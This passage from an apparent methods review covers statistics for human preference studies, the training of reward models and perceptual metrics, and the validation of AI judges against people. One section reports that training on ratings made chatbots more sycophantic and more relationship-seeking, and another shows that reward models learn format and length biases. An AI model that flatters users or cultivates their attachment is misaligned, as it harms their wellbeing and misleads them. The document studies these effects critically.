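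Comparing separate intervals can miss real differences, because two intervals may overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. Suppose two independent scores are 0 and 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their 95% intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.20, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.58. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore uses intervals for the differences, and treats the order of two systems as unresolved if the interval for their difference contains zero. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) instead counts significant pairwise tests, after correcting for the number of tests. With ten systems, an interval for one system's rank involves nine comparisons, and intervals for all the ranks involve 45.

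### Three ways to analyse ratings

If the makers also collect ratings from 1 to 5, they can choose between three kinds of analysis:

| Method | What it tests or estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank test | Whether one system tends to get higher ratings | Gives no difference in points and usually ignores repeated raters |
| Ordinal model | How much a system shifts the odds of a higher label | Usually assumes the same shift at every label |
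| Comparison of means | The average difference in points | Assumes equally spaced labels |

Cooper and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits paired ratings, where the same person rates both systems, or the Mann–Whitney test, which suits separate groups. The signed-rank test still depends somewhat on the spacing of the labels, because it ranks the differences, so it treats a gap between 5 and 3 as larger than one between 3 and 2.

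An ordinal model estimates the spacing. It assumes that each rater has a continuous impression and that four cut-off points divide the impressions into five labels:

ln(P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k)) = c_k − βx − u_i − v_j.

Here c_k is the cut-off above label k, x is 1 for B and 0 for A, and β is B's advantage. u_i is how lenient rater i is, and v_j is the effect of the prompt. Because β is the same for every k, the basic model would be wrong if one system got both more "good" and more "poor" ratings than the other. The makers can check for this by comparing the predicted and observed shares of each label.

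A comparison of means is easier to explain and often good enough. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, collected 16 ratings from 0 to 100 from each participant and analysed them with a linear model that included a term for how high each person generally rates. This corrects for lenient and strict raters, which is essential when people don't all rate the same systems. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but a lenient rater gives every image a 4 and a strict one gives every image a 2. If the lenient rater sees 30 of B's images and 10 of A's, and the strict one sees the reverse, B averages 3.5 and A averages 2.5. A model with a term for each rater would show no difference.

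Some researchers go further and rescale each person's ratings to have the same spread. This stops people who use the whole scale from dominating the result, but it also magnifies small differences between the ratings of someone who found all the images about equally good. The makers could report the result with and without rescaling.

### What low agreement means

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha compares their disagreement with what chance would produce:

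alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two raters judge the 40 heron prompts. Both choose B on 14, both choose A on 10, and they differ on 16. They agree 60% of the time. Of their 80 answers, 44 are for B and 36 for A, so two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 44 × 36 / (80 × 79) = 0.50. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20.

When researchers record choices by system, alpha measures whether raters agree about *which prompts* system B wins, so it can be low even when the win rate is correct. If every rater independently chose B 90% of the time on every prompt, two raters would agree on 82% of trials. Random pairs of answers would agree equally often, so alpha would be zero despite the overwhelming preference for B.

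Recording the same answers as "left" and "right" changes alpha. If B were on the left for half the prompts and both raters saw the same layout, chance agreement would fall to 50% and alpha would rise to 0.64. The story study reports an average alpha of 0.070 when choices are recorded by position and 0.048 when they are recorded by model, so readers need to know which coding a paper used.

Low agreement can come from carelessness, an unclear question or real differences in taste. The story study argues that its low agreement came from taste, because its readers kept a steady pace and most had an overall preference that matched their answers on at least one quality, such as engagement or empathy. A steady pace doesn't rule out answers that would change the next day, and neither does the match, because each reader judged the qualities and the overall preference on the same screen. The study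 also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but if they had chosen by coin toss, all seven would still have agreed on about one pair in 60.

The repeated pairs in the heron study are a better guide, because they show how often raters contradict themselves. If raters contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise, and the makers should check whether the question was clear.

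### Looking for subgroups

When raters disagree, researchers may want to look for groups who prefer one of the outputs. They should list a few plausible groups before the study, such as new and experienced users, and test whether preferences differ between them. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another does not show that the groups differ.

*PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for aligning AI with values around the world, had people in three countries compare its model with an ordinary baseline. The estimated probability of preferring the new model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significant. The paper estimated all three figures from one statistical model with terms for participants and questions, which uses the data better than three separate analyses. The researchers would need an interval for the difference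 between Brazil and the other countries to claim that Brazilians felt differently.

Differences in win rate between groups of raters are hard to measure. If 15 heron raters are new users and 15 are experienced, the 95% interval for the difference between their win rates extends about ten points either way, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

Groups of raters found in the data need testing on new data. The story study sorted its seven readers by how much weight they seemed to give each quality, and rightly calls the resulting clusters exploratory. With more raters, researchers could look for groups using half the prompts and check whether the same people still differ on the other half. This would show whether the tastes persist across prompts, but only a new sample of raters could show how common each taste is.

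### Testing whether two systems are equivalent

The main heron result, 55% with an interval of 48% to 62%, shows neither a preference nor a tie. The 90% interval, which is used to test equivalence, runs from 49% to 61%, well past an upper limit of 55%. Its lower end is above 45%, which would justify replacing A with a cheaper B if the makers had set 45% as the lower limit in advance.

Girard and colleagues' study provides a harder case. Besides comparing systems with each other, they had listeners choose between a synthetic voice and the actor who had originally spoken the words. Listeners said they would rather talk to the best system, made by Cartesia, in 49% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 42% to 57%. That interval implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. An equivalence test with limits of 45% and 55% then has two parts:

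| Test | Distance from the limit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Is the true rate above 45%? | (49 − 45)/3.8 = 1.05 standard errors | 0.15 |
| Is the true rate below 55%? | (55 − 49)/3.8 = 1.58 standard errors | 0.06 |

Establishing equivalence requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the data do not establish it. With limits of 40% and 60%, both tests would succeed, but few developers would call a 60% win rate a tie. Girard and colleagues carefully say that listeners chose the system "about as often" as the actor.

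An easy test can make different systems look equivalent. Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a study was rigorous enough to reveal a difference, and note that direct comparisons and difficult sentences expose more differences. Testing image generators with 40 prompts for a single bird on a plain background would give little evidence of how well they depict flooded car parks.

### What another team needs to repeat the study

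Repeating an evaluation can give very different results. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe attempts by several laboratories to repeat published evaluations of generated text. In one original study, two people checked scientific definitions for errors. Both found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, but in the repeat the figure was 57%, and only one of the three pairs of systems ranked in the same order as before. In another study, people rated from 0 to 100 how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The system that originally came first came last in the repeat.

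Other results were similar when the studies were repeated. In one study, seven people picked the best and worst of four summaries, and the repeat produced nearly identical scores and the same order for all six pairs of systems. Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. When a study of questions and answers for children's stories was repeated, one system's average readability score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the three systems kept their order.

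Belz and colleagues collected 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations from 2023 to 2025 and measured how much the scores varied between repeats, as a percentage of their average. Variation tended to be lower in studies with more raters and fewer possible answers. It averaged 16% for relative judgments and 23% for direct ratings, which suggests that simple comparisons may be more repeatable. But the evaluations also differed in their tasks and systems, so the format may not be the cause.

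The choice of outputs and scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of raters. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge the same eight texts in four formats, with five people using each. GPT-4 came first in every format, but the order of the other three models changed. The researchers had selected the best and worst of each model's 20 texts and averaged their scores. GPT-4 won because both of its texts were decent, although other models had often written the highest-rated single text. This scoring rule rewarded consistency, which readers could not tell from the rankings alone.

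Cooper and colleagues' guide (2025) lists six details that every paper on synthetic speech should give: the number of listeners, the number of samples per system, the number of ratings per sample, the question, the statistical test, and the range and steps of any rating scale. Text researchers often give such basic numbers but leave out other details that affect the result. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, after checking that it agreed with reference labels about as well as people did. The papers often omitted raters' training, language proficiency and pay, and the agreement between raters, especially when people were evaluating models.

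A fuller list for a preference study would be:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main comparison, the smallest difference that matters and the analysis planned in advance |
| Outputs | System versions and settings, the source of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and how the team selected them |
| Raters | Recruitment, entry rules, relevant background, training and pay, with the number excluded for each reason |
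| Screen | The exact question and instructions, a screenshot, the tie option or scale labels, and the rules for order and position |
| Judgments | The number per rater, per prompt and per pair of systems |
| Analysis | The test or model, which sources of repetition it allows for, the treatment of ties and any correction for multiple tests |
| Results | Wins, losses and ties, the win rate in each position, intervals, agreement and how the team coded it, and results with and without exclusions |
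| Files | The prompts, outputs, individual judgments and analysis code |

Even a complete report cannot specify every detail of a study. In the first round of repeat studies, Belz and colleagues tried to resolve every uncertainty about how the original teams had worked. They later gave this up as infeasible and argued that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences in procedure. B's makers could test whether their result holds up by having a second group of raters judge new images for new prompts.

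The individual judgments are the most useful data to share, provided each has a code for its rater and prompt. Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets that identify raters consistently across items. Random codes protect the raters' privacy. With them, another team could recalculate the heron study's interval as 48% to 62% even if the makers had published 52% to 58%.

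## Training metrics and reward models on human choices

The heron study produces a record of which image each rater preferred for each prompt. Developes use such records to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an output, and perceptual metrics, which predict how similar two images look to people. They then use these predictions to select outputs or train a generator, so the raters' habits can affect the product's outputs.

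### From a choice to an update

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, r. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, with a score for each output instead of each system. The predicted chance that the winner beats the loser is σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training tries to reduce the loss, which is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose a rater picks B's heron, but the model scores it 1.0 and A's heron 1.4. The model assigned that choice a probability of σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.91. To reduce the loss, the software raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, both in proportion to the 60% probability the model assigned to the opposite choice. With a step size of 0.5, B's heron rises to 1.3 and A's falls to 1.1. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is now 55% and the loss is 0.60. If the model had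 already given B's heron a 95% chance, each score would have moved by only 0.025.

In practice, the software changes the model's internal weights rather than the scores directly, so the scores of similar images change too. This lets the model score images that nobody has judged. It also means that if B's winning herons tend to have both a proper flood and glossy feathers, the model may learn to give higher scores for glossy feathers.

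*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this loss assumes a preference depends only on the quality of each image, not on how the two interact. The model can therefore score an image on its own, but it can't represent circular preferences.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. Here r is a constant β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chatbot's current probability of giving an answer and its probability before training. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, their scores differ by 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14.

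### Ties, strength and disagreement

The loss requires a winner and a loser, so developers either drop ties or count each tie as half a win for each output, which moves the two scores closer together. The loss also treats slight and strong preferences alike, unless developers give the strong ones more weight.

Suppose 18 of 30 raters choose B's heron. If developers train on all 30 votes, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by ln(18/12) = 0.41, which predicts the observed 60% preference for B. If they keep only the majority choice, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, as though everyone had chosen B.

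Ratings can also serve as training data. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, trained one model on ratings of how well captions matched images and another on the same number of comparisons. The models' rank correlations with people's average ratings were almost equal, at 0.812 for the model trained on ratings and 0.804 for the one trained on comparisons. However, the comparisons appear to come from the dataset's existing ratings, so the result mainly shows that converting ratings to comparisons loses little information. It is weaker evidence about training on new choices collected directly from people.

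### Perceptual metrics from LPIPS to the present

Older measures of image similarity compare pixels or small blocks of pixels. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues wanted a measure that better matched human perception. They showed crowd workers a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies of it, and asked which copy was closer to the original. Each judgment took about three seconds. They collected 484,000 judgments, two for each training example and five for each test example.

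People can consciously decide whether to judge colour, shape or something else, which makes such choices partly subjective. The small patches reduced this problem because they contained little recognisable content. The researchers also ran a test with a right answer, in which they showed people a patch and a distorted copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Metrics that did well on the choices also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93.

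The resulting metric, LPIPS, starts with a neural network that already recognises objects. It compares the network's internal responses to two patches and adds up the differences, using weights learned from the human choices. Two people agreed on 73.9% of test examples on average, while older metrics agreed with people about 63% of the time and unmodified networks 67% to 69%.

Setting the weights improved agreement with human choices in 11 of 12 tests on the outputs of real image software. Retraining the whole network on the choices gave better results on the artificial distortions but worse results on real software, because the network had learned something specific to the distortions in the study.

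In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) compared whole images instead of patches. Whole images can differ in pose, layout and the number of objects. They generated 100,000 sets of three images and asked raters which of two images was more similar to the third. Over ten rounds, they discarded every set on which raters disagreed and kept the 20,019 that had at least six unanimous votes. Their metric, DreamSim, chose the same image as the raters on 96.16% of the sets used for testing.

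The filter produces clean labels and suits a metric meant to capture similarities that nearly everyone notices at once. But it also removes most evidence of disagreement. If people split evenly on a set, six independent votes all match only 3% of the time. If one person in ten disagrees with the rest, they match 53% of the time, so the filter discards about half of such sets and gives most of the others the majority's label, with no record of the minority. The test sets passed through the same filter, so the 96% does not show how well DreamSim predicts choices on the roughly 80,000 sets that were removed.

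LPIPS and DreamSim both remain in use. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) chose DreamSim over LPIPS because DreamSim most consistently scored two pieces of the same texture as closer than a real piece and a generated one. *JLD* (2026) introduces a newer metric that agreed with human scores on 93.3% of pairs of distorted images, compared with 82.9% for LPIPS. This test also excluded hard cases, since it used only the 77% of pairs whose average ratings differed significantly.

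In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) addressed the ambiguity of similarity by telling raters which respect to compare, such as colour, pose or background. Raters saw three images and picked the odd one out in that respect. The researchers dropped a respect if at least three of five raters answered "can't tell". Otherwise, they trained on each image's share of the votes, which preserves disagreement among raters.

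Two raters agreed on these questions 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. DreamSim agreed with raters 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, because neither metric can take into account the respect in which a question asks for images to be compared. The new metric agreed with raters about 65% of the time. On outputs from 17 image-processing methods absent from its training data, it agreed with people ten percentage points less often than people agreed with each other.

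### Reward models for images and text

Researchers trained the main image reward models on datasets collected in quite different ways. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) used a web app in which people wrote a prompt, chose between two images and then saw a new image in place of the one they had rejected. These choices were used to train the reward model PickScore. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead used rankings from hired annotators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added real photographs and images from newer generators.

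| Dataset | Who chose | What they did | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Dataset v1 | Users of the chat platform Discord | Picked the best image | 25,000 |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | Compared pairs | 137,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app | Compared pairs, with ties allowed | 584,000 |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | Hired annotators | Ranked groups of images | 798,000 |
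| Human Preference Dataset v3 | Hired annotators and users of the image generator Midjourney | Compared pairs or picked a favourite | 1.17 million |

Open apps collect choices from people with real requests, but a few requests can make up much of the data. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's records used prompts that appeared more than 50 times. Their own source of user prompts was also skewed, with about 15% naming the artist Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences, which made them easier to judge but less like what users type.

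Wu and colleagues had one annotator rank each group of four images for training and ten annotators rank each group for testing. Each ranking yields six pairwise choices. Using one annotator per training group covers many prompts with few judgments and saves the repeated judgments for the test, where they matter more. Agreement between annotators ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% depending on which two generators they were comparing, so another annotator would have chosen differently for many of the training pairs from closely matched generators.

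Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments for each pair and trained only on pairs with an agreement level above 95%. If that level is the share of annotators who agreed, only unanimous pairs qualify, since even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Annotators had to match reference answers from professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, which favours people who share the artists' taste.

The reward model in *HPSv3* predicts a bell curve for each image instead of a single score, and averages the predicted win rate over both curves. A score difference of 2 normally implies an 88% win rate. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 78%. This is a sensible way to represent doubt, but the filter had already removed much of the human disagreement from which the model could have learned when to doubt. (The Midjourney choices, each made by one user, did not go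 through it.)

Some newer projects change what annotators are asked or replace human annotators with AI. *DyCoRM* (2026) has annotators agree on criteria for a prompt, then compare two images on each criterion and overall, with ties allowed. It keeps a label only if more than 70% of annotators agree. *PosterReward* (2026), which covers graphic design, uses AI to collect preference labels because human annotation takes so long. A model trained on those labels learns human preferences only to the extent that the AI's preferences match them.

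Language reward models use the same loss and a similar mixture of labels. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 700,000 preference pairs from many sources, which developers have used to train several strong open models. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback, another common dataset.

### What the model inherits from the study

A reward model receives the outputs but not their positions on the screen, so it can't learn to favour the left. If researchers balance the positions, raters' preference for the left mostly adds noise, though a preference as strong as Copilot Arena's also makes real differences look smaller. If the new system always appears on the left, the model will learn to favour whatever distinguishes that system's outputs, such as glossy colours.

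Length and lists are part of the output, so a reward model can learn to reward them. Training on that reward can make a model use them consistently even if people prefer them only slightly. Suppose people choose an answer with a list over an otherwise identical one 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this correctly adds 0.20 to the score of every answer with a list. A developer who generates both versions and keeps the one with the higher score will always keep the list, although people chose the version without it 45% of the time.

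Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained the format they were testing. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format, and always labelled the formatted answer as preferred. After training the reward model, they measured how often it scored the formatted answer higher in 200 new pairs of this kind.

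| Biased pairs added | Wins for answers with lists | Wins for answers with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Even the largest addition was only about 500 pairs. These pairs were unusually effective because only the format could explain which answer won, and the rest of the data contained no formatted answers that lost. Real votes also favor formatting, but the signal is weaker and noisier. In about 50,000 Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. A chatbot trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text in its answers.

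Removing the formatted examples discards a lot of training data and does not reliably eliminate the bias, as the reward model still slightly favoured bold text. Style control can reduce the effect of format on the scores, but may also remove differences due to real quality. The researchers found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, possibly because GPT-4 had to score specific qualities such as honesty before the labels were calculated. Study designers could ask human raters for similar judgments, although Wu and Aji found that separate questions did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

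Limiting length during a study may not stop a model from learning to write more. The chatbots in PRISM, a 2023 study in which people from 75 countries rated AI answers, were instructed to stay under 50 words. *PRISM-X* trained a chatbot on those ratings, and the average length of its opening replies grew from 306 to 355 characters. The odds that a user would choose a reply were 57% higher for each additional 100 characters.

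### Pooling people with different tastes

Pooled choices can look the same whether raters form two groups with opposite preferences or all slightly prefer B. In either case, a generator trained to maximise the resulting reward will produce B's style for everyone, which does far more harm if there are two groups.

The result also depends on who is in the pool and how many pairs each person judges. Suppose 20 younger raters choose B 60% of the time, ten older raters choose it 30% of the time, and everyone judges the same number of pairs. B wins 50% of the pooled choices. If users are evenly divided between the two age groups, B's win rate among them is 45%.

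Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for unrepresentative rater pools by giving each person equal weight, however many answers they gave, and adjusting the mix of people. One version trained only on a panel of 145 PRISM raters, selected by a lottery with quotas to resemble US adults. Another kept everyone but weighted each person by their chance of being selected. They evaluated the trained models against 75 principles written by a separate representative US panel. The model trained on the selected panel came first under all six ways of combining the results, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one. But training on a representative pool still produces a single compromise, which can leave a large minority with outputs they dislike.

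Training a model for each person avoids the compromise but requires more choices than most people will ever supply. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fitted separate image rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs.

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. Its researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and had each talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Llama, an open language model. Another had further training on everyone's ratings, and a third also learned a set of numbers representing each person's tastes. The fourth had no further training but received a written description of the user. All four answered the same opening message, and the user picked a favourite:

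| Chatbot | Share of first choices | Later rating compared with the ordinary model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. If the odds of choosing one chatbot over another did not depend on which others were offered, the personalised one would beat the pooled one in about 53% of direct choices. Fradkin and colleagues had predicted a much larger benefit from tailoring answers to a user's tastes, at 68%. *PRISM-X* suggests that people share enough preferences for pooling to work well, but also that users may have returned to their old topics, which would have made the pooled model partly personal already. Written descriptions did poorly largely because the replies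 were shorter, and the researchers expect larger models to use such descriptions better.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did, but when they only read the real conversations, they reversed the top two. They were much worse at predicting individual people's favourites. After reading a person's conversations, a simulated user named that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

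Simulated users also had a strong position bias. In their own conversations, they ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time, while real people ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users may be adequate for finding large differences between systems, but not for measuring a gain as small as the one from personalisation.

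### Is the trained model aligned with human judgment?

Developers often describe a metric or reward model trained on human choices as aligned with human judgment or preferences. Good evidence supports a limited version of this claim. Weights learned from artificial distortions made LPIPS better at judging the output of real image software. In *PRISM-X*, people preferred chatbots trained on ratings from two years earlier and said they would pay more for them. The preference held even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study had not assigned. When the researchers showed participants their old descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

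The claim that a metric reflects human preferences is weaker when the outputs differ from those it was trained on. PickScore and HPS v2.1 agreed with people at close to chance level on the multi-subject images in *MIBE*, and both had been trained on choices about other kinds of image.

A model can also predict choices well without predicting what is good for people. In *PRISM-X*, an AI grader scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on human ratings made replies more specific (up 0.46 points), but also more sycophantic (0.50) and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user (0.63). Users rated replies higher when they had more of any of these traits, even with length held equal. Specific advice is probably useful, but sycophancy may not be. *PRISM-X* cites experiments in which sycophantic AI reduced helpful behaviour towards others and repeated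 contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment, though it did not follow its own users long enough to measure such effects.

Preference can also diverge from accuracy. If lay raters like inaccurate medical answers as much as doctors' answers, as they did in Shekar and colleagues' study, their judgments give a reward model no basis for scoring the accurate answers higher. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of their preferences more precise.

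A reward model trained on the heron study would predict which of two side-by-side images people like those 30 raters would pick in a few seconds. Its makers should hold back some prompts and raters for testing, and also test it on pairs that differ only in gloss or only in whether the car park is flooded. If adding gloss raises the score more than leaving out the flood lowers it, a generator trained on that reward is likely to produce glossy images that leave out the flood.

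## Checking an automated judge against people

An automated judge scores or compares outputs in place of a person. It may be a reward model or a general AI model instructed to pick the better of two images. B's makers could use one to test every new version of their generator overnight, but they first need to know how closely its judgments match people's.

### Running the comparison

The makers could check a judge in five steps:

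1. They draw pairs of images at random from the kind the judge will later compare, leaving out any pair they used to train the judge or to word its instructions.
2. People choose between the images, with positions balanced. At least some pairs need several raters.
3. The judge compares each pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. If its choice changes, each system gets half a win.
4. The makers count how often the judge matches people on the same pair.
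5. They compare the judge's overall win rate for B with people's.

A judge can do badly on single pairs and still rank systems correctly, because random errors cancel out. Suppose people choose system B's image over system A's 60% of the time, and the judge matches a person's choice with probability 0.65 whichever image the person chose. The judge then chooses B's image in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs. That understates B's lead, but over 5,000 independent pairs it is about four standard errors above 50%.

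An automated judge that agrees with people on most pairs can still pick the wrong winner overall if its errors favour one system. Suppose people prefer system B to system A in 55% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 90% of pairs. If every error turns a win for B into a win for A, the judge prefers B in only 45% of pairs. The judge's makers therefore need to compare it with people on both individual pairs and overall win rates.

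Some metrics can compare systems but not individual outputs. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) collected 15,600 comparisons of ten-second music clips from more than 2,500 participants. Half the questions asked which clip people preferred, and half asked which better fitted a description. The researchers then tested metrics on the 12 AI models that had made the clips. The Fréchet audio distance metrics measure how far a whole set of generated clips is from a set of real ones, so they can't compare two clips.

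The version of the metric that best matched people's musical preferences analysed the clips with a music-trained CLAP, a network that links sound to text. Its published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.85 with people's preferences. But it ranked Suno v3 above Suno v3.5, people's favourite, so a developer who trusted it would have kept the older model. Bradley–Terry scores from the human choices imply that v3.5 would beat v3 about 56% of the time, close to the margin B's makers are looking for.

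### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose 70% of people prefer B's heron to A's. If a judge picks B with probability q, it matches a randomly chosen person's vote with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

If 70% of people prefer response B to response A, a judge can match at most 70% of individual votes on that pair, which it does by always picking B. Two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time, because each picks B with probability 0.7. A judge that always sides with the majority therefore predicts individual votes better than another person does.

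Comparing the judge with the majority of several raters raises the ceiling, but a small panel can have an unusual majority:

| People who prefer B | Two people agree | Best judge against one vote | Best judge against the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 55% | 59% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 99% |

With two people's votes on each pair, researchers can estimate the highest rate at which any automated judge could match a single person's vote. If the two people agree on a share g of pairs, this limit is about 0.5 + 0.5√(2g − 1). For example, if they agree on 58% of pairs, the limit is about 70%.

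A study that collects only one vote per pair can't estimate the ceiling, the highest agreement with people that a judge could reach. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found that three AI judges matched 68% to 69% of recorded preferences between long answers. A simple regression on nine measured qualities, such as coherence and completeness, matched 68%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of 39,716 Arena votes, excluding ties. These judges may have missed much of what people cared about, or may have been close to the ceiling.

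A human benchmark can also be too high. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour. They report that a single designer agreed with their group's majority 74% of the time. But the majority includes that designer's own vote, so even five people tossing coins would score 69% by the same measure. The published vote counts imply that a designer would agree with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting an even split as half a match.

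The nine automated systems that Zhu and colleagues tested matched the majority of five on 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs, worse than a designer even against the lower benchmark. The systems included HPS v2.1, PickScore and six open vision models of up to 33 billion parameters, so the result does not show how the largest commercial models would do. A small model that the team trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, which is well below 74% but about what another designer would achieve.

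### Position and length

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI judges on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. The judges chose an answer or a tie on five criteria, then did so again with the answers swapped. The table gives results for four of them, as percentages of the comparisons with a valid verdict in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | First answer won both times | Second answer won both times |
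|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

The bias towards the first answer was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness. It was more than twice as large in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. A check in one language or on one criterion is therefore weak evidence about another. All 12 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

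The automated judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one nine percentage points more often than people did. The gap was largest for naturalness, and in Hindi people chose longer answers slightly more often than the judges did. Differences in content may explain part of the gap.

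Showing each pair in both orders balances position bias but does not reveal the judge's preference in pairs where position determined the verdict. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which AI models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. In the runs with position data, order decided a median of 40% of items (range 8% to 84%). Counting these items as half wins pulls the result towards 50%. For example, if order decides 40% of pairs and B wins 60% of the rest, B's win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%.

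Position bias can be stronger for one system's outputs than for another's. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, its verdict depended on the order for 72% of the items with its own text and 26% of those with other models' text. Its own descriptions won 83% of the verdicts that were the same in both orders, but 63% overall. The makers should therefore report the share of inconsistent verdicts for each pair of systems. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a statistical model that includes ties and gives position bias opposite signs in the two orders, as in the formulas for human raters.

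Position bias matters more when the judge's choice determines what a user receives. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had vision models choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about life in ten countries. People had already rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. A 4-billion-parameter judge chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changing the order altered its choice on 60% of prompts. The images it chose had an average rating of 0.77, compared with an expected 0.73 for random choice and 0.93 for the best available images.

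Keeping only the prompts on which this judge made the same choice in all three orders worked well. Its choices on those prompts beat random choice by 0.14, while its choices on the rejected prompts were slightly worse than random. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family had almost no preference for the first image, but changing the order still changed its choice on 43% of prompts. Its choices on those prompts were better than random, so the same filter mostly discarded good decisions.

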